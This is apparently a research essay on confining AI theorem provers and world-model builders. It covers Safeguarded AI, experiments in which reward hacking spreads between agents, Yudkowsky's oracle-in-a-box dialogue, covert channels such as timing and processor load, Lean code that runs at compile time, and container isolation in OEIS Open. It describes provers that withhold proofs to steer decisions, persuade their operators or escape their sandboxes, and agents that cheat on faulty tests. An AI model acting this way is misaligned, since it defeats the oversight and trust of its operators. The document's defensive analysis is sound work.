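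Yan's participants had no software background and little at stake, so a prover's operators would probably be more careful. But most of a prover's requests would look like the phone call, since an honest prover would also ask for more time, a larger library or a paper behind a paywall.

Questioning the AI system doesn't necessarily help. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a business case. When they challenged its answer, the model gave more supporting statistics, then apologised and flattered them, and then used a widening range of arguments, but it rarely gave way. Newer models may concede more readily, but an operator who asks a prover to justify a request still gives it another chance to persuade.

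### Why a world model needs more contact than a theorem

Someone gives the prover a theorem statement before the search begins, and the prover could then complete the search without further human input. The builder of a world model has no such statement to work toward, and needs data, usually also the knowledge of people who work with the system being modeled, and sometimes experiments. No proof-checking kernel can determine whether the finished model is true of the world.

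A power grid makes a good example. It is one of the possible applications listed by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a programme at ARIA, the British funding agency. The plan also lists jobs for AI in building world models, such as reading physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, proposing corrections to data, learning from measurements over time, and discussing parts of the model with experts. For a grid, the work might go as follows, with an experiment added:

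| Stage | What the AI system does | Contact with people | Contact with equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the network | Reads line capacities and generator limits from company files | Engineers supply missing figures | File servers |
| Cleaning the data | Proposes which meter readings to correct or discard | Engineers approve the changes | Stored meter data |
| Learning local practice | Asks how staff respond to faults | Control-room staff answer | None |
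| Running an experiment | Asks for a brief change in a generator's output, to measure the response | Managers approve it, engineers carry it out | The live grid |
| Writing the specification | Helps to define an acceptable risk of blackouts | Managers, regulators and the public | None |
| Keeping the model current | Adds new solar panels and power lines | Engineers review updates | Live data feeds |

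All six stages involve people, and four also involve equipment. Only the experiment needs a physical change to the grid, and it is the stage where bad advice could do immediate damage.

The data-cleaning stage shows how much can depend on one piece of advice. Suppose that a controller keeps 800 megawatts of generating power in reserve above the forecast demand, and that the specification allows a shortfall in at most one hour in 10,000. The world model describes the errors in the forecasts as a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, a measure of their typical size. If Z is a standard bell-curve variable, the chance of a shortfall in a given hour is:

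> P(shortfall) = P(Z > 800/σ)

If σ is 200 megawatts, the probability is P(Z > 4), or about one in 32,000. The controller meets the specification, and a prover can prove it. If σ is really 300 megawatts, it is P(Z > 2.67), or about one in 260. The grid would then be short of power for about 34 hours a year, instead of one hour every three or four years.

Suppose the raw data give a σ of 300, and the AI system recommends discarding some of the largest errors as meter faults, which lowers σ to 200. This may be good advice, because meters do fail. An engineer has to decide whether to follow it, based largely on the AI system's explanation. The company has a reason to agree, because with a σ of 300 it would have to pay for about 1,120 megawatts of reserve. The kernel accepts the safety proof whether or not the meters were faulty.

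More careful review might not settle the question. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed data on four questions and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that they came from AI. These reviewers and an AI reviewer each found no major errors in most of the analyses they examined. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

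The paper raises the concern that a researcher could steer an AI agent to a preferred conclusion through reasonable choices alone. An AI system with its own aims could do the same. It would choose among defensible models much as Christiano's genie chooses among valid proofs. The genie's proofs all establish the same theorem, however, while two defensible models of a power grid can differ on whether the power stays on.

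### ARIA's two plans

ARIA has published two plans for this programme, called programme theses, which describe quite different ways for people and AI to work together.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed that AI "copilots" close to human level would help write world models under the supervision of experts in each field. Because every later guarantee would depend on these models, teams of people would have to audit them. Other AI systems would search for safety proofs and train the controllers. ARIA would fund all the machine learning in a single British organisation with world-class cybersecurity. Its staff would work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements and device rules, and a board would decide what to release.

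Dalrymple said this security was needed because success would make AI easier to misuse, so the models and methods must not leak. A building that stops people from taking weights out would also make self-exfiltration harder, but the thesis doesn't present the secure environment as containment for the AI. It doesn't specify what the copilots could access from inside or what they could ask of the experts supervising them. The omission was understandable in 2024, when copilots could do very little on their own.

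In the May 2026 thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann responds to faster progress than ARIA had expected. The agency cancelled the secured machine-learning project and moved its £18 million to software tools. Ammann describes fleets of AI agents writing models, specifications and proofs in parallel, instead of copilots. The checker would sit close to the language model that writes the proofs, possibly in the same place, so that agents could propose and check steps quickly. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database, which would also keep a history of failed attempts.

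People would direct all this through steering and auditing tools, which are meant to let a small team "reliably steer, audit, and trust" a much larger fleet. Ammann recognises that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Some of the planned tools would therefore point out hidden assumptions and counterexamples, or show reviewers where their attention is most needed.

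The thesis sets out no plan for confining the agents. It assumes that people can gain a lot from AI agents without blindly trusting them, but lists as an open question how much this depends on the agents being aligned and reliable. The assumption is sound for the proofs the agents output, but weaker for everything the checker doesn't cover. Human-AI teams would write the specifications, and AI would help people articulate their goals. If AI also decides which parts of a model most need attention, it influences both what the auditors look at and what they find.

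Moving the checker closer to the model also has a drawback, because a prover that aims for acceptance could interfere with the checker more easily if both ran on the same machines. The operators could keep the fast checker for the search and check the final proof again on separate machines. A second check wouldn't protect the world model, which has no equivalent of the kernel.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

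In a fleet, most of what an agent reads comes from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when some of it is dishonest. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

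Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Agents cheated far more often if their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents with this sentence, 30 cheated, against 4 of 68 agents in teams without it, whose record of teammates' work was still empty. What the record contained mattered even more. These results come from different experiments with the same OpenAI model:

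| What agents saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then read the record cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still leaves a working example for others to copy, which makes Ammann's plan to preserve failed attempts look riskier. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

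Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they objected early. In one experiment, a cheater's work led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning in the team's chat, and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

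All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would start in practice. The results probably apply less to theorem proving than to world models, because a kernel is a far better test than the faulty ones, and agents would seldom find an accepted false lemma to copy. The tests for a world model are much weaker than a kernel. If one agent discarded awkward meter readings until its model fitted past data, and the database marked the result as accepted, other agents might well do the same for their parts of the grid.

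### Remedies and their costs

Operators can limit their exposure by replacing the prover's free text with fixed-format reports. If a prover may send only one of four codes each hour (working, proof ready, fault, or giving up), each code carries at most two bits, so a six-week run could send at most 24 × 42 × 2 = 2,016 bits, or about 250 characters of plain text. By comparison, the AI systems in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words per message. Operators can measure processor use themselves and have the kernel count the lemmas proved, although a prover could inflate this count with trivial lemmas.

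Without free text, a prover can still convey some information in a form that a kernel can check. For example, if the operators mistype a theorem and make it false, the prover can submit a proof of its negation instead of explaining the mistake. Other uses of free text are harder to replace. Alpöge steered Claude towards certain approaches early in the search for the Riemann proof, which takes a conversation. The operators would also get no exposition of the proof, at least from the prover.

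Shortening the messages alone would only partly limit a prover's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to about 55 words per message and a human writing speed, it lost its advantage over elite debaters who had trained against it. But it still persuaded people as well as those debaters did, and most operators would want a prover to be less persuasive than that.

Operators need to set rules for granting more time or access before the run, and then keep to them. Such rules fail easily, as Yan's experiment shows. One group set its own rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant asked, this group approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, a higher share than people with no rules approved. A rule such as "six weeks and no new access" avoids this problem, but sooner or later it will stop a search that was a day from success.

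Reviewers who have had no contact with the run are useful because they haven't spent weeks reading the prover's reports. For a theorem, they need only the statement and the checker's result. For a world model, they also need evidence that the AI system hasn't selected. In the grid example, they could set aside a year of data before the work began. A bell curve with a σ of 200 predicts forecast errors above 400 megawatts in about 200 hours of that year. If σ is actually 300, there will be about 800 such hours, and the AI system couldn't explain them by blaming faulty meters in earlier years.

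This test is demanding because the reviewers must know as much about power grids as the model's builders, who have to work without the most recent data. It also covers only conditions that occurred during the year. A storm that disables wind farms and power lines together may come once in 20 years, so for such events the reviewers must again judge an argument.

Other AI systems could do some of the reviewing. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, researchers again planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on the related job of finding important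 choices that an agent made without telling its user, such as discarding a batch of meter readings. Reviewers built on the same model as the prover would be a poor choice for either job, since they might share its aims.

Limiting what people read also conflicts with monitoring the prover. Safety staff have to read transcripts to notice an agent planning a break-in, and everything in those transcripts comes from the prover. The operators could let transcript readers stop a run but not extend it or grant the prover anything. Manipulating these readers could then only keep them from intervening, although that might be enough for a prover that was already misbehaving.

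When an AI system proves theorems, the operators can tighten these restrictions until the prover is sealed and never communicates with a human being. They can't go that far when it builds world models, because somebody has to tell it how the control room responds to a fault, and somebody has to understand the finished model well enough to object to it.

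## How narrow a prover's connection to the world can be made

Operators can seal a prover off from people and networks, but running it is pointless unless they let some output through. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines two people trying to make that output as small as possible. The title refers to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

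### From a chamber on the Moon to a single bit

In the dialogue, Alice proposes safer and safer designs for a powerful AI, and Bob finds fault with each. She begins with an oracle, which only answers questions. Bob replies that this is no safer than its goals, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define as a goal. He adds that a restricted AI is also less useful, so the gain in safety has to be worth the loss. Alice then stops relying on the AI's goals and restricts what it can do:

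| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers | The radio waves leaving the chamber also depend on the currents in its circuits |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about the hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Tell it nothing about people | It may work out a great deal from its own code |
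| Allow answers of only a few bits | It can send more through the timing of an answer |
| Fix the timing | A few bits seem too few for anything interesting |
| Ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI | Nobody can trust the answer, which may favour a future hostile AI |
| Have it prove theorems chosen in advance, let a checker output 0 or 1, then destroy the machine with thermite | This might work, but it is now useless |

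Bob accepts the last design as possibly safe because of the checker, although the question about policies also had a one-bit answer. When Alice asks about policies, the AI can give either answer, and nobody can tell whether it is honest. The checker outputs 1 only if it receives a valid proof, so the AI can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. If a proof exists, the AI can still withhold it and get a 0, as Christiano's genies could.

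Destroying the machine with thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, prevents the AI from leaving anything on it for a later run to find. The precaution has some basis, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used material left over from earlier runs to get back into one of the company's systems.

Bob is right to say only that the design might work, because Alice never properly answers his objection about radio waves. She says the AI couldn't work out how its computations affect the waves. But this is a guess about the limits of a very intelligent system, and Bob soon rejects a similar guess, that the AI would remain ignorant of people.

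Most of Alice's earlier restrictions were familiar ideas. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined several ways to control an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and concluded that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They warned that an oracle could work out people's weaknesses and offer each person what they most wanted. Even unselfish operators would be vulnerable, because it could offer them an end to war or disease.

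*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists five of the controls that researchers had proposed for an oracle AI: locking the machine away, giving it no means of moving physical objects, limiting it to yes-or-no answers, running it in a simulated world, and resetting it after each question. Unlike these controls, a proof checker gives people a reason to believe the oracle's answer, at least when that answer is yes.

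Sarma and Hay focused mainly on a more limited kind of oracle, a component that answers questions in one field for a larger AI system. Their main example is computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas and which they want to combine with theorem provers. They argue that flaws in such a component aren't risky in themselves, but that a larger AI could exploit them. For example, the usual formula for the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Setting n to −1 after integrating leads to division by zero, although the correct answer is ln x. If a checker accepted an algebra system's results without proof, a prover could search for mistakes like this one and use them to get a false theorem accepted. One remedy they describe is to build the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which then proves every simplification correct.

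Alice's final design reverses this arrangement by putting the powerful AI inside the oracle, where it uses the proof assistant as a tool. Limiting the questions to mathematics therefore does not limit the AI's abilities.

### Counting the bits

If the people outside can distinguish N possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits of information. This gives a limit for each design, whatever code the prover uses:

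| What leaves the box | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One verdict, released at a fixed time | 1 bit |
| One verdict, released at any second within 72 hours | about 19 bits |
| A thousand verdicts, each released at a fixed time | 1,000 bits |
| A proof of 100 kilobytes, released at a fixed time | 800,000 bits |

Timing accounts for about 18 of the 19 bits, because there are 259,200 seconds in 72 hours and log₂ 259,200 is just under 18. A device outside the prover's control can remove those 18 bits by holding every verdict until the 72 hours are up. It should also report 0 if no proof has arrived by then. Otherwise silence would be a third possible answer, and the limit would rise to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

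The prover may control less than these limits allow. If 400 of 1,000 statements have no proof, the checker outputs 0 for all 400 whatever the prover does, so the prover controls at most 600 bits. The rules of logic also determine much of a written proof, but it's hard to calculate how much, so it's safest to assume the prover could use all 800,000 bits.

A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or two or three lines of Lean, which is far too little for a prover to smuggle out its weights through its verdicts. But the number of bits doesn't determine how much harm a message can do. Suppose the operators ask for a proof that design A for a power-grid controller meets its specification, and plan to build design B if they get a 0. The prover might prefer B because B has a weakness that the specification overlooks. It could then get B built by withholding the proof for A, which takes one bit.

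The limits are useful because they let the operators know how many possibilities to plan for. With one verdict, they can write down in advance what they will do after a 1 and after a 0. If they are content with both plans and keep to them, the prover can't use its choice of verdict to bring about anything they haven't already considered. In the example, they would have to examine B as carefully as if the prover had recommended it.

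Review gets harder quickly as the number of verdicts grows. Ten verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, which a patient team could review. A thousand verdicts have about 10³⁰¹, so the team could review only general rules, such as that no decision may depend on more than one verdict. If people read the proof itself, the team can't list their possible reactions at all.

### Larger answers from yes-or-no questions

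The sealed box can do more than settle famous conjectures. A comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, another copy of the dialogue, points out that the box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, such as whether any 200-bit input makes a certain program crash within a million steps.

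If the answer is yes, the operators can find the input itself with about 200 more verdicts, one for each bit, just as Christiano got a proof out of his genies one symbol at a time.

The weakness is that the box can check only "yes" answers. When they ask whether any such input begins with 1, the prover can falsely answer "no" and steer them towards one that begins with 0. By doing this at each later bit, it can choose which of the working inputs they find. This may not matter if they are looking for an input that causes a crash, but it would matter a great deal if they were looking for a design to build.

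A contributor to an online forum proposed solving this problem with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier puts unpredictable questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A standard example concerns two networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that they are really different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier tests this as follows:

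1. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
2. It shuffles the dots and shows the prover the result.
3. It asks which network this was.

If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 40 times in a row is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. After 40 correct answers, the verifier has therefore checked that no rearrangement makes the networks match, without going through the rearrangements.

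A theorem of computer science extends this to every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Moderate" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) One such question is whether any solution comes before a given one in alphabetical order. The operators can therefore ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions, and the prover fails unless it supplies that solution and convinces the verifier that no other comes before it. The prover and the verifier may exchange many messages, but these stay in the box.

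This improves on Christiano's scheme because the prover can no longer choose among solutions by lying about which ones exist. It can still fail on purpose, which the forum proposal describes as a potentially fatal obstacle. The proposal suggests giving several AIs problems of different difficulty and looking for suspicious failures, although this requires people to know how hard each problem is. It also suggests that the operators commit in advance to which question they will ask after each possible answer. The prover's answers could then still determine which of the planned questions they ask, but couldn't lead them to ask any others.

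The proposal leaves open how much extra computing the prover would need, and for long proofs it is probably far more than is feasible. There are 2⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings the size of a 100-kilobyte proof. A prover with good ideas can find a valid proof without trying them all, but to convince the verifier that no shorter proof exists, it has to rule out every shorter string, and nobody knows a general shortcut for that. The method looks more promising for short solutions, such as the 200-bit input.

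The check also depends on keeping the verifier's random choices secret. In the network example, a prover that could read the verifier's memory would know which network the verifier had picked and would pass every round, even if the two networks were identical. So the operators need a secure barrier inside the box, between the prover and the verifier, as well as one around the box.

### Whether a verdict is worth having

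Bob calls the final design useless because he can't see how it would save the world. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he replies that mathematics would advance but the danger from other AIs would remain. He works at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, and says its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want, since "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". He estimates that such a box would have put their field a week or a month ahead. Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems, but Bob objects that this would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design later AIs.

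Yudkowsky objects to the lack of a suitable theorem, not to mathematical AI itself. The forum post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as saying in a later debate that he would switch to this research if a machine-readable proof of one theorem were enough to save the world. He thought it would probably be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover without goals of its own than a general AI without them. Such a prover might rely on a vast memory of shallow patterns and a very deep search. The best-known provers of 2026 are general-purpose models instead, so they offer little support for this hope, though they don't show that a shallower prover is impossible.

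Hubinger and colleagues object more broadly to asking AI only for outputs that a machine can check, because people can formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and the verifier itself may have vulnerabilities. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives a reason for part of this objection: no derivation from axioms and definitions alone can settle whether something an AI has learned from data is correct. A sealed box could prove that a power-grid controller keeps enough power in reserve if forecast errors have a certain typical size, but it couldn't prove that the errors are that size.

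These objections should be reconsidered now that AI provers are good. By an ordinary standard of usefulness, there is clearly a demand for proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the improvement in provers to the leading models of late 2025. These models make practical the kinds of formalization that, only a few years ago, were usually attempted only by research groups with years of specialist experience. The cost has also fallen. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that proves theorems in Lean, spent a few hundred dollars of computing on each problem it solved, not counting the cost of screening the full problem set. Its successes were concentrated in a few areas of mathematics.

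But people who want proofs usually want to know more than whether a statement has been proved. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found that its proof sketches, including failed ones, helped them understand the problems. A sealed box would have destroyed those sketches. A bare 1 can still be very useful to mathematicians, because they have proved many theorems by assuming that some conjecture is true. A 1 for that conjecture would remove the need for the assumption, but it wouldn't explain why the conjecture holds.

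A verdict without a proof is also harder to trust. After Lean's developers repaired two kernel bugs in July 2026, anybody who had kept a proof could check it again, but somebody with only a positive verdict from June would have had to repeat the search. The operators could put several independent kernels in the box and release a positive verdict only if all of them accept the proof, though a single proof can sometimes exploit bugs in two kernels. They could also store the proof on a disk that nobody reads and give it to a new checker if a bug turns up.

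Mistakes in the theorem's statement are another problem. Suppose somebody formalizing the theorem about even numbers accidentally assumes that m is both even and odd. No integer is both, so anything follows from the assumption, and the prover can prove that m + n is even without using any fact about n. A reader of the proof would probably notice. An operator who saw only a 1 would have to think to ask separately whether the assumptions contradict one another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* argues that AI-generated proofs make it more important than ever to review and test specifications. A sealed box would remove one way people discover that a specification is wrong.

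The box seems best suited to checking existing software, which is a limited but useful task. Suppose a hospital has a program that controls its infusion pumps and a formal requirement that no pump may exceed a set dose. The hospital mainly needs to know whether the program meets the requirement. An output of 1 answers that question, provided the requirement is right. After a 0, the operators can ask whether any input below a certain length breaks the requirement and, if one does, find it bit by bit.

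Proofs about AI systems fall somewhere in between. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people don't have to follow every line of a generated proof, but must understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicts that once AI can write Lean proofs at a nearly superhuman level, the bottleneck in theoretical AI safety work could move from solving problems to posing them. Both agree with Bob that choosing the theorem is the hard part, but they are much more hopeful than he is. They have some reason to be, because proofs that are easy to get also help people choose. A researcher with 50 candidate definitions of "safe" could find out which ones have absurd consequences and drop them.

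For that kind of work, a very narrow box is slow. If every verdict takes 72 hours and each question depends on the last answer, a thousand questions take more than eight years. An ordinary prover returns an error message within seconds and shows what remains to be proved. The operators could run a thousand sealed machines at once, but only if they had chosen all the theorems beforehand. They could shorten the wait for easy questions, but if a theorem takes six weeks to prove, they must wait at least six weeks.

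Some outputs that a machine can check are dangerous. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests that the owners of a mathematical AI could use it to attack widely used encryption and to find unknown security flaws in software. Anybody can test a stolen key or a working attack, so a sealed AI that is limited to checkable outputs could still provide them. Even if a narrow channel protects the owners from the AI, they could still use what it produces to harm other people.

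### Other ways out of the box

The limits in bits apply only to the answer. If the prover has another way to affect the world, everything it can send by any route matters. Even if the verdict carries only one bit, a covert channel that carries one bit per second would carry 259,200 bits in 72 hours, which is about 32 kilobytes, or enough for a long letter.

If a prover has an ordinary network connection, the size of its answer barely affects how much information it can send out. At a million bits per second, which is slow by modern standards, it could send about 259 billion bits in 72 hours. Replacing a 100-kilobyte proof with a single verdict would reduce that total by about 0.0003 percent.

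OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though their answer channel was narrow, as each only had to submit a flag to the scorer. They attacked through other connections, so a stricter scorer or a shorter flag would not have protected Hugging Face.

Operators can also create a channel by accident while trying to keep control. Suppose they distrust the prover's progress reports and replace them with their own measurements of how hard its processors are working. A screen shows the load every minute as a whole number from 1 to 100. The prover can influence each number by choosing how much to compute, so each number can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Over 72 hours that comes to almost 29,000 bits, from a box whose official answer is 0 or 1. The operators could instead show only a warning light that comes on if the load passes a fixed limit, and leave the detailed record unread until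 the run is over. The prover then couldn't use the record to get anything from them during the run, but anyone who read it later would still be reading something the prover had helped to write.

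## What present-day proof searches are given and denied

Nobody seems to run a prover in a box as narrow as Alice's, but in some of the best-documented proof searches of 2026, the prover settled open problems without a network connection. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes one such set-up in detail.

### Open problems without a network

OEIS Open is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It consists of 492 unproved conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue whose contributors often add guesses about patterns they have noticed. For example, a contributor conjectured in 2025 that when the squares of the numbers from 1 to n are each divided by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. An AI model proved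 the conjecture in a run that cost $86.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues assembled the conjectures to test Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). They used Google's Gemini to pick 500 promising but not famous conjectures out of 2,649 and translate them into Lean, then dropped eight for technical reasons.

Adamczewski gave ordinary language models a command line, a text editor, Lean, Mathlib, Python, the computer algebra system SageMath, and a tool that reported how much time and budget remained. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation. Being able to run programs matters for proving negations, because a counterexample can be very large. One model disproved a 2013 conjecture by showing that it fails at n = 550,172.

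Each attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent its budget or had worked for 72 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the full set of 492 conjectures, resolving 147 (30 percent) with a budget of $50 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 percent of a random subset of 100, with $200 each. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the full set (9 percent) at a similar cost per success. AlphaProof Nexus used a much more elaborate search but a slightly older language model, so newer models probably account for part of the difference. Some of the resolved conjectures may also have been mistranslated by Gemini, since Adamczewski did not recheck the translations.

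The results also give a rough estimate of how much extra computing helps a prover. The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. At that rate, an extra dollar adds about 0.09 points after $50 has been spent on a run and about 0.02 points after $200. A prover that maximized only P(c), its chance of finding a proof, would still have a reason to seek more money at $200, though the next dollar would help only a quarter as much as at $50.

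### Why compiling a proof needs its own container

A software container is a kind of sandbox that packages a program with the files it needs. Adamczewski used three for every attempt and gave none of them network access:

1. The model works on its proof in the agent container.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean, which turns the text of the submitted proof into a compiled file.
3. The scorer container receives the compiled file and runs SafeVerify, a program that decides whether it proves the right theorem.

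Only the text of the proof leaves the agent container. If the model tampers with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, it gains nothing, because the other containers have their own copies.

The separate container for compiling is necessary because building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. A proof file can define its own tactics, and it can also make Lean do things that have nothing to do with the proof:

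```lean
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "hello"
```

When Lean processes a file containing this line, it creates a file called `note.txt`. The line adds nothing to any theorem, so the kernel has nothing to reject. If Lean compiled submissions in the scorer container, a similar line could overwrite the verdict. The documentation for *SafeVerify* lists such attacks among the things the program doesn't check for, and recommends compiling in a sandbox.

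A computer may have to carry out instructions in p before the kernel can check it, so the earlier description of a run as a pair (p, e), in which the checker just reads p and returns a verdict, is too simple. A prover can act after its run has ended, on whatever machine compiles its proof. Operators could isolate a prover for six weeks and then undo that isolation by compiling its proof on an office computer with an open network connection. Anyone who downloads and builds the proof takes the same risk.

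One remedy is to compile the proof once, in a sealed container, and export the finished steps as plain data. Other people can then check them without running any of the prover's code. International Business Times reports that independent checkers validated an exported version of the Riemann proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a broader rule. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires strong isolation for model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's outputs, which would seem to include a proof compiler.

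According to Adamczewski, three things in OEIS Open still have to work correctly:

- Lean's kernel, which has had serious bugs
- SafeVerify
- the isolation of the containers

SafeVerify rechecks every statement and proof in the submission with Lean's kernel. It then confirms that the target theorem is present and unchanged, that the submission hasn't altered any definition the theorem depends on, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend, performs much the same checks.

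Adamczewski also ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator. Comparator didn't confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that had been rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources, so the score fell from 147 to 144. The two programs agreed on 142 of the 149 conjectures that at least one of them counted as solved. This is good evidence that the score is about right, but it isn't evidence about whether the containers would hold a prover that tried hard to escape.

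### What the provers could do without

One obvious reason to give a prover a network connection is to let it read other people's work. Adamczewski tested how much this access would help by giving the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Scores on the 100-conjecture subset didn't rise, so going without the library didn't measurably hurt these searches. For problems where papers do help, operators can copy them into the container before the run starts.

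This finding may not generalize. A hundred conjectures are too few to reveal a gain of two or three percentage points, and Adamczewski did not try the library with the two strongest models. The models had probably seen many of the papers in training. A library also can't help much with a problem nobody has written about, and most of the conjectures have received little attention. For 47 percent of them, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references.

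For other problems, access to the literature matters a great deal. In November 2025, OpenAI published a paper that credited its model GPT-5 with solving ten of Erdős's problems. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that the model had instead searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that had been overlooked. Without access to those solutions, it would have had to find its own.

A prover without a library of known results may also invent them. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that several of AlphaProof Nexus's best failed attempts relied on lemmas that the system had fabricated and described as established results. Lean would never have accepted a finished proof with these gaps, so the fabrications wasted effort but didn't threaten the correctness of the result.

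Communication between agents also seems to matter less than one might expect. AlphaProof Nexus comes in a basic version, whose agents work separately with no shared memory, and a full version, whose agents build on one another's attempts and can call a specialised prover. The full version solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, and the basic version later solved the same nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Similarly, OEIS Open scores didn't improve when Adamczewski let models delegate work to subagents and keep a persistent memory. Forbidding agents to communicate would make it harder for them to organise as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Operators who did this might pay more for a few hard problems but would probably still solve them.

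Some provers have managed with fewer tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* describes a model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using only text. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a larger collection of unsolved problems in Lean and describes tests in which the researchers also hid existing proofs from the models. These are the conditions in each case:

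| Search | What the prover had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | The problems and nine hours | Internet, tools and code |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | An editing tool, Lean and a specialised prover | Permission to edit outside marked parts of the file |
| Formal Conjectures, test with tools | A command line and Lean | Internet and existing proofs |
| OEIS Open | A command line, an editor and mathematical software | Any network connection for its tools |

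AlphaProof Nexus's tools may be only slightly safer than a command line. Lean can run code while it compiles a file, so a prover that can edit the file and send it to Lean may be able to run any program. The shorter list of tools doesn't offer much protection unless operators isolate the computer that runs Lean or block such code.

The result with the library is even less likely to hold for world models, which depend on recent data and on what people such as control-room staff know. Operators can copy in a set of measurements, but the AI system may need a figure halfway through the search that nobody thought to include.

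### Preventing cheating and containing a prover

Adamczewski uses containers to make the scores trustworthy. If a model broke out of one, rented a server and then submitted a valid proof, the score would still be correct, but the design would have completely failed to contain the model.

The two purposes call for different precautions. Containers normally share the operating system of the computer they run on, so one flaw in that system can let a program out. Someone running a benchmark with public models might reasonably accept this risk, but a container would be a poor choice for a prover that was good at finding such flaws. Covert channels also matter little for a benchmark, because a signal sent through disk timing can't make a false proof valid.

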